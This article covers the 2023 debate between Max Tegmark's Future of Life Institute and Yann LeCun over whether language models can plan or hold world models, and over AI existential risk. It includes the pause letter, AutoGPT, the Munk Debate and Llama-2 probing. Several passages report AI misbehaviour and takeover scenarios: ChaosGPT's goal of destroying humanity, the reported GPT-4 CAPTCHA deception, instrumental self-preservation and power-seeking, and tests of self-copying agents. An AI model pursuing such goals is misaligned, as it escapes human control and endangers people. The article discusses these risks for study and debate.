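# Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute against Yann LeCun on planning and world models

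## LeCun's objection and the pause letter, to early April 2023

Yann LeCun and Max Tegmark have argued in public since 2023 about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could soon threaten human survival. LeCun is a professor at New York University (NYU) and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In 2023 he was also chief AI scientist at Meta. He holds that the systems behind products such as ChatGPT cannot plan and have only a shallow grasp of the physical world, so fear of human extinction from AI is premature. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014. Fortune (2023) named Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as FLI's founders and counted the institute among the most vocal groups calling for regulation of AI. Tegmark replies that such gaps in ability close faster than experts expect, and that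 simple programs around a language model already make it pursue goals.

LeCun's half of the argument came first, and it was about engineering.

### Reacting and planning

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, an early reply to LeCun, illustrates this loop with a sentence about a banana, in which the network outputs "ana", then runs again with "ana" added to the text and outputs a space. Researchers call the method autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input.

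*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed a different kind of machine, with six modules. A perception module estimates the present state of the world from sensors. A world model predicts how that state will change, on its own or after a given action. A cost module assigns any state, real or predicted, a single number for how bad it is. An actor generates sequences of actions, a short-term memory stores states along with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other five modules for the task at hand.

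Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery. LeCun's machine, driving on the same snow, would use its parts together to plan. Perception encodes the scene, and the actor generates a candidate sequence of actions, such as holding the present speed into the next bend. The world model computes the states that would follow, each from the state before it and the action taken there, and the predicted states include a skid. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total, perhaps by braking earlier, and the loop repeats until it reaches a plan with a low total. The machine then carries out just the first action or the first few before it looks at the road and plans again.

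Control engineers have worked this way for decades, under the name model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the machine would instead learn its world model and part of its cost function from data. The rest of the cost function would be hard-wired and would contain the machine's basic drives and safety guardrails.

LeCun called this procedure Mode-2. In Mode-1, which the paper also labels "reactive behavior", the actor maps the present state straight to an action and uses neither the world model nor the cost. LeCun also described LLMs as "reactive" in February 2023. The basic loop of an LLM resembles Mode-1 because it takes in text and outputs a token without predicting where several continuations would lead and choosing among them. LeCun went further in the 2022 paper, writing of LLMs that "dynamically specifying a goal in such models is essentially impossible". He also expected a system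 trained on text to have only limited common sense, because much of common sense comes from dealing with physical things and appears in no text.

In the same paper, LeCun suggested that because Mode-2 planning is slow, a machine could train a Mode-1 policy to imitate the results of its planning, and afterwards act well without planning. By that account, a purely reactive system can produce good plans, at least in situations like those it trained on. Neither a sensible nor a silly itinerary from a chatbot therefore settles whether LeCun is right. Unfamiliar problems are a better test, because a system cannot rely on plans it has already absorbed.

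The system was also still only a design. LeCun called the configurator its "most mysterious" part, left open how it would break a task into subgoals, and expected the work to take many years. The paper sets a standard that LLMs fail to meet, but it offers no evidence that a machine meeting that standard could yet be built.

### Errors that multiply

In March 2023 LeCun added an argument from arithmetic, which became his best-known case against LLMs. He made it at a debate that the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness had announced for 24 March, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, with LeCun on the "yes" side. He then posted it in a Twitter thread, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces.

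Let *e* be the probability that any one token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is correct only if none of them leaves it, which has probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If *e* is 0.01, or one wrong token in a hundred, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. Better training can reduce *e*, as LeCun acknowledged, but cannot bring it to zero. At an *e* of 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, the same as a 100-token answer at 0.01. LeCun concluded that a real solution would have to give up autoregressive generation.

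The algebra is right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists its assumptions: *e* is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing later in the text repairs an earlier mistake. LeCun has been open about assuming independence. PPC Land quotes a slide from an NYU seminar that includes the words "assuming independence of errors", and according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun granted in a 2024 interview that the assumption is strong.

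Independence means that a mistake at token 50 does not change the chance of a mistake at token 51, which would be odd in a system that computes each token from the ones before it. But dropping this assumption does not necessarily improve the LLM's predicted reliability. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how one wrong token corrupts the text on which all later tokens depend. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect, in which the chance of failure grows by a constant factor at each step, making long answers even less reliable than LeCun's curve predicts. The paper presents the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

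The argument that reliability falls more gradually as answers get longer has more support. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only about 5 to 10% of tokens, such as those in a factual claim or a logical connective, depend on distant context, while the rest get easier to predict as the text goes on. Reliability would then depend on the number of key decisions, which may grow much more slowly than the number of words. They also cite majority voting, in which sampling several answers to each problem and keeping the most common one raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. That gain would be hard to explain if every long answer went wrong in the same way. However, the paper is a synthesis of other people's results, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

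The possibility of recovering from errors matters most. Miranda suggests replacing LeCun's formula with a two-state chain, in which a text can go off course and also return. If each token has a 1% chance of taking an on-course text off course and a 10% chance of bringing an off-course text back, the chance of being on course settles near 91% (0.10 divided by 0.11) within a few dozen tokens and stays there at any length. These figures are only an illustration. They apply to tasks where the end result counts, such as a proof that a program checks, but not to tasks where the first wrong token does the damage.

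LeCun's wording is compatible even with this. If a correct answer may include "no, that is wrong, start again", then a slip that the model later fixes stays within the tree of correct answers, and *e* covers only errors the model does not recover from. The formula still holds, but *e* could then be far smaller than the rate of visible slips, and it could shrink as the text goes on. If it shrinks fast enough, the probability of a correct answer levels off above zero. The argument therefore depends on how large *e* is in a real system and whether it has a floor, which can't be settled by algebra.

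### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023, two days before the NYU debate and about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. Failing that, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

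The signatories' main reason for a pause was that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that these systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks. They asked whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda, automate away all jobs and perhaps one day replace humanity, and held that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions.

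By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures; the total later passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, headed the list and had advised FLI's staff on the text. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Tegmark signed too. So did Gary Marcus, whom LeCun's 2022 paper cites for the view that deep learning cannot reason properly without added machinery for handling symbols. His signature shows that a person could think poorly of current systems' reasoning and still want a pause.

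The letter rests on the assumption that systems only a little beyond GPT-4 might bring dangers nobody could foresee, and might arrive before anyone had worked out how to control them. Without that assumption, there would be little reason to ask for a six-month pause. The letter was not addressed to LeCun, and it contains nothing about planning or world models and no forecast in years.

### LeCun and Ng against a pause

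According to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*, LeCun tweeted about the letter, "I disagree with its premise." He later deleted the tweet. He gave his reasons in early April, in an online conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records the conversation.

LeCun first called delaying research "a new wave of obscurantism". He argued that governments should regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft, and leave research and development alone. But he also described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, not research. If so, a pause on larger successors to GPT-4 would mostly affect work he was willing to see regulated, and the remaining disagreement is about whether to intervene before a lab trains a system or after a small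 trial has shown real harm.

LeCun preferred to wait until there was a system to test before working out how to make it safe. The first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and people improved the brakes and added seat belts as the need became clear. Nobody can design a seat belt for a car that does not exist, and he saw no blueprint yet for a machine with human-level intelligence. He thought people overrate LLMs because they mistake fluency for intelligence. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while no robot can clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher. An LLM trains on something like a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He said LLMs can reproduce plans "that they stored in their memory", but "they can't really plan".

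Those comparisons are good evidence that LLMs learn inefficiently and that robots lag behind. They are weaker evidence about danger, because a system that needed a trillion words to acquire a skill still has the skill. The comparison with cars is also limited, because it only works for accidents that hurt a few people and leave everyone else free to fix the design. Ng thought AI accidents would stay of that kind because governments can order companies to shut down their servers, but FLI feared losing that kind of control.

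LeCun's position comes apart into three claims:

- LLMs cannot plan and have no adequate world model.
- A system needs both to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.
- Concern about such a catastrophe is therefore premature.

The arithmetic of multiplying errors concerns only what LLMs can do. It cannot show that disaster requires planning, and LeCun did not argue for that step in the conversation with Ng, though the comparison with seat belts depends on something like it. The "therefore" also depends on an unstated premise about time. Even if LLMs are harmless because they cannot plan, concern is premature only if machines that can plan are far off, or if making them safe will be quick. LeCun was trying to build such machines, and had "no question" that AI would match or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades.

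So a critic can accept everything LeCun said about LLMs and still reject his conclusion, either by describing a catastrophe in which people or other software do the planning, or by arguing that AI will soon gain the missing abilities. Proving that LLMs can plan would not be enough to refute him, because he also had a separate argument. He held that machines will have no urge to dominate unless somebody gives them one, and that designers clever enough to build a superintelligence (an AI far beyond people at nearly all cognitive tasks) should be clever enough to set its objectives well.

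The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, before the conversation with Ng, had already answered some of these objections, but it does not discuss planning or world models. It responds to the charge of obstructing science by saying that the pause would cover a very small number of developers and would not affect other research or products already on sale. It also gives readers who think human-level AI is hype examples of harms that do not require it. For instance, researchers showed in 2022 that a model built to design medicines could design biochemical weapons instead. A human supplies the goal and the plan in that case, so the example challenges LeCun's second claim, though designing a weapon falls far short of causing extinction.

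FLI's precedent for a pause was the halt to experiments on recombinant DNA that led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on safety rules; FLI credits those rules with speeding up biotechnology afterwards. Ng thought the containment rules that came out of the conference were a good idea, but found the comparison with AI poor. A virus from a laboratory was a plausible danger in 1975, whereas an AI that escapes and outwits humanity would have to be far more capable than anything in sight. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* reports his estimate that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can was 30 to 50 years away. FLI worked on the assumption that it would come "sooner than many expected", named no year, and conceded that it might be wrong. The labs did not stop. FLI's newsletter a year later carried the headline *A pause didn't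 happen. So what did?*

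## AutoGPT and the Munk Debate, April to June 2023

The pause letter contained little about how a language model might become dangerous. Tegmark went further in an essay that TIME published on 25 April, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He compared superintelligence to the asteroid in the film *Don't Look Up*, which scientists see coming and almost nobody else takes seriously.

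Tegmark agreed with LeCun on one point, though without naming him. He wrote that it would be naive to assume that the fastest way from human-level AI to superintelligence is to train ever larger LLMs on ever more data. He argued that better designs must exist, because Einstein's brain outdid GPT-4 at physics after learning from far less data, and it ran on 12 watts. LeCun had made a similar observation about teenagers learning to drive, which he took as evidence that LLMs would not reach human-level intelligence. Tegmark concluded that an AI able to do research could find the better designs itself, and that somebody would ask it to. But he assumed a machine that could already do AI research, so his argument doesn't address LeCun's doubt about whether an LLM could become one.

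Tegmark also answered people who say that AI cannot have goals. He asked whether that would reassure someone being chased by a heat-seeking missile. The missile has no desires, but it follows its target wherever the target goes, and that is enough of a goal to endanger the person it is chasing. In LeCun's terms, however, a missile only reacts, whereas Tegmark's larger claim was about behaviour that requires planning. He argued that a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal.

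In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman the same month, Tegmark came even closer to LeCun's diagnosis. According to *Max Tegmark on Existential Risk and a Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence Training*, a forum discussion of the interview, he suggested that reasoning requires recurrence, in which a network feeds its results back into its earlier stages. Transformers, the networks behind LLMs, pass information in only one direction. A forum commenter thought outside software might supply this loop by storing a model's text and feeding it back in.

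LeCun replied to Tegmark in a Twitter thread on 27 April. He compared AI safety to turbojet safety, which engineers could not work on before they had a turbojet, and said nobody had a design for a machine even as smart as a dog. Until someone had a half-credible design for human-level AI, he wrote, "we are discussing the sex of angels". At worst, he argued, engineers would fail to make such machines safe and would not deploy them.

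That last step assumes companies will notice the danger in time and then hold back. Tegmark's essay had already given reasons to doubt this. He listed four old precautions for powerful AI, all of which the industry had ignored: don't teach it to code, don't connect it to the internet, don't give it a public API and don't start an arms race. An API lets outside programmers call a model from their own software, and by April 2023 one of them had used OpenAI's API to make GPT-4 do more than chat.

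### How AutoGPT works

Tegmark wrote that people had already asked GPT-4 to make self-improving AI, in one case with the goal of destroying humanity. He linked to a newspaper story about ChaosGPT, a bot that somebody had made by giving that goal to AutoGPT, a free program.

AutoGPT is a scaffold, meaning ordinary software that gives a language model a goal, memory and tools, and calls it repeatedly. Its developer, Significant Gravitas, described it in *Auto-GPT* as an experiment that would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". The user types in a role and a few goals. The program puts these into a prompt with the available commands and a record of what has happened so far, and asks the model to choose the next command.

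*AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces such a prompt from 18 April. GPT-4 has to reply in a fixed format, with a thought, the reasoning behind it, a short plan, self-criticism, a summary for the user and a single command. It is also told that every command has a cost, so it should finish in as few steps as possible. Ordinary code then extracts the command from the reply and runs it.

The project's own demonstration was harmless. Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT* describes a "Chef-GPT" whose two goals were to create an original recipe for the next event, such as Easter, and save it as a file. A run of this kind, shortened to two cycles, goes as follows.

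| Step | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| History in the prompt | "I was created" | The search and its results |
| Plan from GPT-4 | Look up Easter dishes, then write a recipe and save it | Write the recipe and save it |
| Command from GPT-4 | Search the web for Easter dishes | Write this text to a file |
| User | Approves the command | Approves the command |
| Program | Runs the search and stores the results | Creates the file and records that it did so |

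GPT-4 only produces text. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* uses a similar recipe example to explain that the model proposes a web search and the program carries it out. GPT-4 also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program must paste in a summary of past actions each time. Grootendorst shows that the first call, which has no past actions to summarise, contains the words "I was created" instead. *Explain Auto GPT* prints part of a real run in which the model proposed saving search results to a file and gave its own short-term memory as the reason. The program then waited for the user to authorise the command, so a person could stop the run at every step.

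LeCun had written in 2022 that it was essentially impossible to give such models a goal on the fly, but AutoGPT's users did so with a sentence of English. The program still does not plan in LeCun's sense. Its "plan" is more predicted text. No separate world model predicts the result of each possible command, and no cost function compares plans. AutoGPT finds out what a command does by running it, which is fine for a recipe search but bad for irreversible actions. GPT-4 may still predict some consequences internally as it writes a plan, but we cannot tell from the scaffold whether it does.

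The agents of 2023 also mostly failed to reach the goals they were given. (An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction.) In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave agents 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four agents on 12 tasks related to whether an AI could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. LeCun's arithmetic about tokens helps to explain such results because it also applies to steps. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right and never recovers from a mistake finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the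 time. AutoGPT was not competent at pursuing goals in 2023, though later agents did much better.

Some of the best-known evidence for scheming AI was also weaker than it looked. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, looked into the story and told The Hub (2023) that GPT-4 could not access the web. She said a person typed everything in and suggested using TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

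### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and Mitchell debated Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio in Toronto at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, took "existential threat" to include human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Tegmark opened with the idea of a blast radius. According to *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary from Video Highlight, he used rocks, bombs, nuclear weapons and bioweapons to show that the damage one technology can do keeps growing. He then cited a tweet in which LeCun had said that engineers would make AI safe by refining it step by step. Tegmark said that this may work for weaker technologies but not for superhuman intelligence. The same objection applies to LeCun's earlier comparisons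 with cars and turbojets.

He described three routes to disaster, which he had also set out for The Hub before the debate. In the first, an AI relentlessly pursues a goal that conflicts with human goals, much as people have wiped out species by clearing forests for money. In the second, an AI perfectly obeys an owner who wants to kill as many people as possible. The third could happen even if the AI is obedient and its owner isn't murderous. Companies that refuse to let AI replace their workers, and eventually their chief executives, lose to companies that do, and the same happens to armies and governments, until people are no longer in control or needed.

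LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot plan applies to all three routes, because Tegmark was talking about machines that outdo people at everything, including running companies and armies. If such machines are far away, the disasters are too. The objection is weakest against malicious use, where a person can do the planning, as in FLI's example of biochemical weapons. To that threat LeCun replied that the good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI, and that social networks already rely on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. Mitchell thought malicious use was the only plausible route, but doubted that AI gave attackers anything new enough to get past all the layers of protection in a modern society.

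She also argued against the idea that an AI might wipe out humanity to fix the climate, saying that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand what they meant by the request. In a comment on Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), a reader replied, as neither of her opponents had, that the machine might understand perfectly well and not care.

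At the debate, either Tegmark or Bengio said that ChatGPT has no goals of its own but that people can give it goals by putting a wrapper around it. Video Highlight's summary does not specify which of them spoke. The remark is a partial answer to Mitchell, who had told The Hub that AI systems "don't want anything". Even if she is right, a program like AutoGPT would still make the model pursue whatever goal its user typed in.

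Tegmark's performance drew criticism from outside LeCun's team. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *MUNK DEBATE ON AI (COMMENTARY)*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster called the panellists' arguments largely speculative and strongly disagreed with Tegmark about the blast radius. Another of von Wendt's readers accused him of appealing to authority and reversing the burden of proof. The second charge has some basis, because Tegmark asked his opponents for extraordinary evidence that AI was not a threat, when the motion required his own side to show that it was. Mitchell made a similar complaint on stage and demanded scientific evidence rather than speculation. But no experiment can measure how often superhuman AI destroys a civilisation, and if she would accept only that kind of evidence, nobody could justify a warning.

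Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the closing vote by email. They first reported a result of 61% to 39%, but their final tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists this as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. As von Wendt pointed out, nobody knows how many people answered the email, so the shift could easily be chance. On 28 June, Munk Debates posted that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. That doesn't follow, because many people could have switched in both directions and still produced a net shift of three points.

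### How fast gaps close

In his interview with The Hub, Tegmark gave his clearest reply to people who think dangerous AI is far off. Griffiths reminded him that LeCun had put current AI at about the level of a rat. Tegmark answered that rats can't translate English into Chinese or turn a lullaby into a sonnet. He added that even three years earlier, most AI researchers had thought mastering language was decades away, and that they "were all wrong". He did not mention planning. Applied to LeCun's objection, his argument would be that experts misjudged the last great gap in AI's abilities, so it is unsafe to assume the next one will take decades to close.

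Tegmark had already answered one obvious objection, that nobody understands planning well enough to build a machine that does it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, he pointed out that engineers took about 100 years longer to build a mechanical bird than an aeroplane. Machines might likewise gain an ability by a route that resembles neither a brain nor LeCun's six modules.

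Tegmark's example of language is only one case, though, and he chose it knowing how it had turned out. Driving progressed more slowly than LeCun had predicted. Muehlhauser quotes an old post in which LeCun told readers that "your car will soon drive itself better than you can drive it". By 2023 a few companies ran driverless taxis in parts of some American cities, but nobody sold a car that could drive itself everywhere. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* excerpts a later conversation in which LeCun was still asking why no machine could learn to drive as fast as a teenager. Mitchell told the Munk audience that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had also thought superintelligent machines were on the way.

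Forecasters have thus been wrong in both directions, and their record supports wide uncertainty more than short timelines. The kind of ability that is missing may also matter. Text is plentiful and a wrong word usually does little harm, whereas a self-driving car has to handle rare events and its mistakes can kill people. Planning in software or mathematics, where a computer can easily check the result, seems closer to language, while planning in a kitchen or on a battlefield seems closer to driving.

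Neither side offered precise dates. In his TIME essay, Tegmark called superintelligence a nearer concern than most people's retirement. He told The Hub that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years or even one, but didn't say he expected it himself. It had not arrived by June 2025. Bengio was more careful. He agreed with LeCun that current systems lacked what he called System 2, a term psychologists use for slow, deliberate reasoning. But he said many people were working on it and it might take a few years or decades. Because preparing would also take a long time, he wanted to start immediately in either case. His argument is better than Tegmark's because it doesn't depend on the experts all being wrong.

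### Whether LeCun's own machine would be safe

As the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes understood the four positions in *Munk AI debate* (2023), Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might come in 5 to 20 years, partly because of what LLMs could do. LeCun thought human-level AI might come in the same period, but from other research such as his own. Only Mitchell ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Byrnes complained that all four kept discussing how soon it would come and whether LLMs would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. A threat can be existential even if it is distant, as a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would be.

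In Toronto, LeCun proposed objective-driven AI, in which a system plans actions that satisfy built-in objectives and safety constraints. He had described this machine in his 2022 paper, but now presented it mainly as a way to keep AI under control. An LLM's behaviour comes from its training, and its makers can only hope that good behaviour carries over to new situations. LeCun's machine, by contrast, would check each plan before acting on it. Suppose a kitchen robot has the objective of clearing a table and a constraint against moving blades near people. If its world model predicts that the quickest path would take a knife past a child's hand, the robot drops that plan and looks for another. LeCun also wanted to hard-wire emotions such as empathy. Engineers would start with a machine about as smart as a mouse, confined to a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), and check that it behaved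 before building a smarter one.

The robot can avoid only harms that its world model predicts and its constraints cover. LeCun told The Hub that he had not built the system, "so we don't know if it works".

LeCun was more certain of his earlier point that machines would have no urge to dominate. He said baboons and chimpanzees have that urge because they evolved in hierarchies, while orangutans lack it because they did not. Bengio answered that a machine could seek power without the urge, as a means to its goals, because survival is useful for almost any goal and control over its surroundings would help it survive. If so, LeCun's constraints would have to hold against a capable planner with a reason to find gaps in them.

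Byrnes thought this was the real disagreement. LeCun believed he knew in outline how to build a subservient human-level AI, but Byrnes expected the same design to produce AIs that pursue their own interests with "callous disregard for humanity". If Byrnes is right, LeCun's answer to malicious use also fails, because it relies on good people defending themselves with powerful, obedient AI that nobody knows how to make. Byrnes supported the motion even though he agreed with LeCun and Mitchell that LLMs are a dead end.

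A later post, *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), is more sympathetic to LeCun's method and suggests that making AI safe by trial and error may be the most realistic way forward. The post also says the debate would have been more interesting if LeCun's partner had agreed with him that human-level AI can easily be made safe and been able to argue for it, instead of expressing general doubt that such AI was near. Because only LeCun made that case, the audience heard little about how his constraints would work or what might make them fail.

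LeCun also made a concession that Tegmark could have used against him. He told The Hub that autoregressive LLMs "are intrinsically unsafe", and that if scaling them up did lead to human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe as well, though he did not believe it would. He bet that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years, or by June 2028, replaced by systems that were easier to control and perhaps able to reason and plan. His confidence about safety therefore depended on this forecast. If the labs kept LLMs and found ways to make them plan, he and Tegmark would have much less to disagree about.

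## Whether language models contain world models: the dispute from October 2023

LeCun's case at the Munk Debate relied on the view that LLMs have only a shallow grasp of the world. In October 2023 Tegmark challenged that view with an experiment from MIT. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for "an actual map of the world" inside Llama-2, a family of language models that LeCun's employer, Meta, had released that summer.

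### Reading a map out of Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names and headlines. Three lists covered places in the whole world, the United States and New York City. The other three covered historical figures from the past 3,000 years, songs, films and books since 1950, and New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each entry through Llama-2 and recorded the network's internal activity at the entry's last token. In each layer, that activity is a list of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the model's size.

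They then trained linear probes on these numbers. A linear probe is a simple regression that tests whether a quantity can be read from a network's internal activity. For a place, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a latitude, then does the same with other weights to get a longitude. If *A* holds the recorded activity, *Y* the true coordinates and *W* the weights, training finds the *W* that minimises

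‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

The first term is the error on the training names. The second penalises large weights in the probe, which limits how much it can memorise those names. Fitting the probe does not change Llama-2.

The score, R², comes from names that the probe did not train on. It is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the average location every time. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

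| List | Names | R², smallest Llama-2 | R², largest Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

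With a score of 0.911, the probe's typical error is about 30% as large as the guesser's. In New York, where the score is 0.359, it is about 80% as large, so the probe recovers little of the city's layout. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected this, because most of the schools, churches and bridges on the list are obscure. They pointed out that the largest model did much better on New York than the smaller ones.

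A high score can also be misleading. Llama-2 might only have a marker for each country, one that switches on for places in France and another for places in Japan. The probe could then learn from its training data to output the middle of France whenever the French marker is on, so the locations of the countries would be stored in the probe and not in Llama-2.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes by leaving a country out of the training data and then having the probes locate places in it. They measured error as the share of all predictions that fell closer to a place's true location than the probe's prediction for that place, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a borough of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. The probes tended to get a missing country's position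 right relative to other places, but not its absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this "weak evidence" that the map was in the network, and acknowledged that a hierarchy of regional markers could produce the same pattern. With historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119), though a missing century usually has a known one on either side.

### Space neurons

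A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons whose weights closely matched the probe's. They found "space neurons", whose activity varies with the location of the place named, and "time neurons", which do the same for dates. These neurons had developed through training on next-token prediction alone.

They then interfered with a few of these neurons in the smallest model. They fixed one neuron at a time at zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where Llama-2's predictions worsened most. With one space neuron switched off, Llama-2 was about a seventh as likely to predict "Europe" at the end of a phrase calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. Switching off another mostly worsened its predictions of codes for tropical climates. They also set a time neuron to a series of values while Llama-2 completed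 a sentence saying that a song, film or book was written in "19". Changing that one value was enough to change the decade it predicted.

These tests are better evidence than the probes, because they show that the neurons affect the output. But the passages were the ten worst affected for each neuron, so they don't show the average effect. Neither test checked whether Llama-2 uses locations to work out anything spatial, such as a distance.

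When Tegmark announced the results on X, he declared that LLMs were not "mere stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for systems that string words together without understanding them. "Llama-2 contains a detailed model of the world, quite literally!", he wrote. The first abstract also referred to "literal world models", although Gurnee and Tegmark conceded in the body of the paper that they "conjecture, but do not show" that these representations belong to a causal model used for prediction. In another version of the abstract, they called their evidence "preliminary". In the final one, they wrote that LLMs have the "basic ingredients of a world model", which is much closer to what the experiment found.

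### Marcus and Davis on the map

Gary Marcus, who had signed FLI's pause letter, accepted the results but rejected the interpretation. People mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, so a system that tracks which words occur together will place them near each other. Marcus argued that such correlations "aren't causal, semantic models", because nobody can rely on them to answer new questions. He added that researchers had been using much simpler methods to extract rough geography from text since at least 2009. Gurnee and Tegmark cite some of that work, but note that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023), a blog post about the announcement, includes a similar complaint from Chomba Bupe, who wrote that self-organizing maps, an old kind of neural network, had long produced such pictures.

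Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author on an earlier book, noticed that the probe had put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. He proposed asking the model how far one of those cities is from a city the probe had placed correctly. If the model uses this map, its answer should contain the same error. Davis was willing to bet at very long odds that it would not.

That is the kind of test the paper lacked, though a failure would be hard to interpret, since the misplacement could come from the probe instead of Llama-2. Davis also objected that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees and never joins the ends. That flaw could also come from the probe, because Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a linear regression to those numbers, which would have produced a straight line even if the network represented a globe.

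### The exchange on X, November 2023

In late November the argument spread to Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, and to Andrew Ng. Marcus pointed out in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that they were arguing about both whether deep learning understands anything and how governments should regulate AI.

Hinton and LeCun argued on 25 November about whether LLMs understand what they say. Hinton had asked LeCun for his view, and LeCun reposted his answer and summarized it by saying that current designs lack world models and the ability to plan and reason, which they would need for even "cat-level intelligence". That month he also complained that LLMs, despite all the text they train on, still hadn't learned that if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A.

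Hinton made his best-known argument on the other side in a talk in Toronto in October. He said neural networks cannot be pasting together text from the web, because they store weights, not text. Marcus replied in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* that weights can hold memorised text, and that The New York Times had filed a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. But a network that can recite an article may also have sorted place names by longitude, so memorisation doesn't rule out a world model. Marcus judged that LeCun had won this exchange, since Hinton had "just an intuition".

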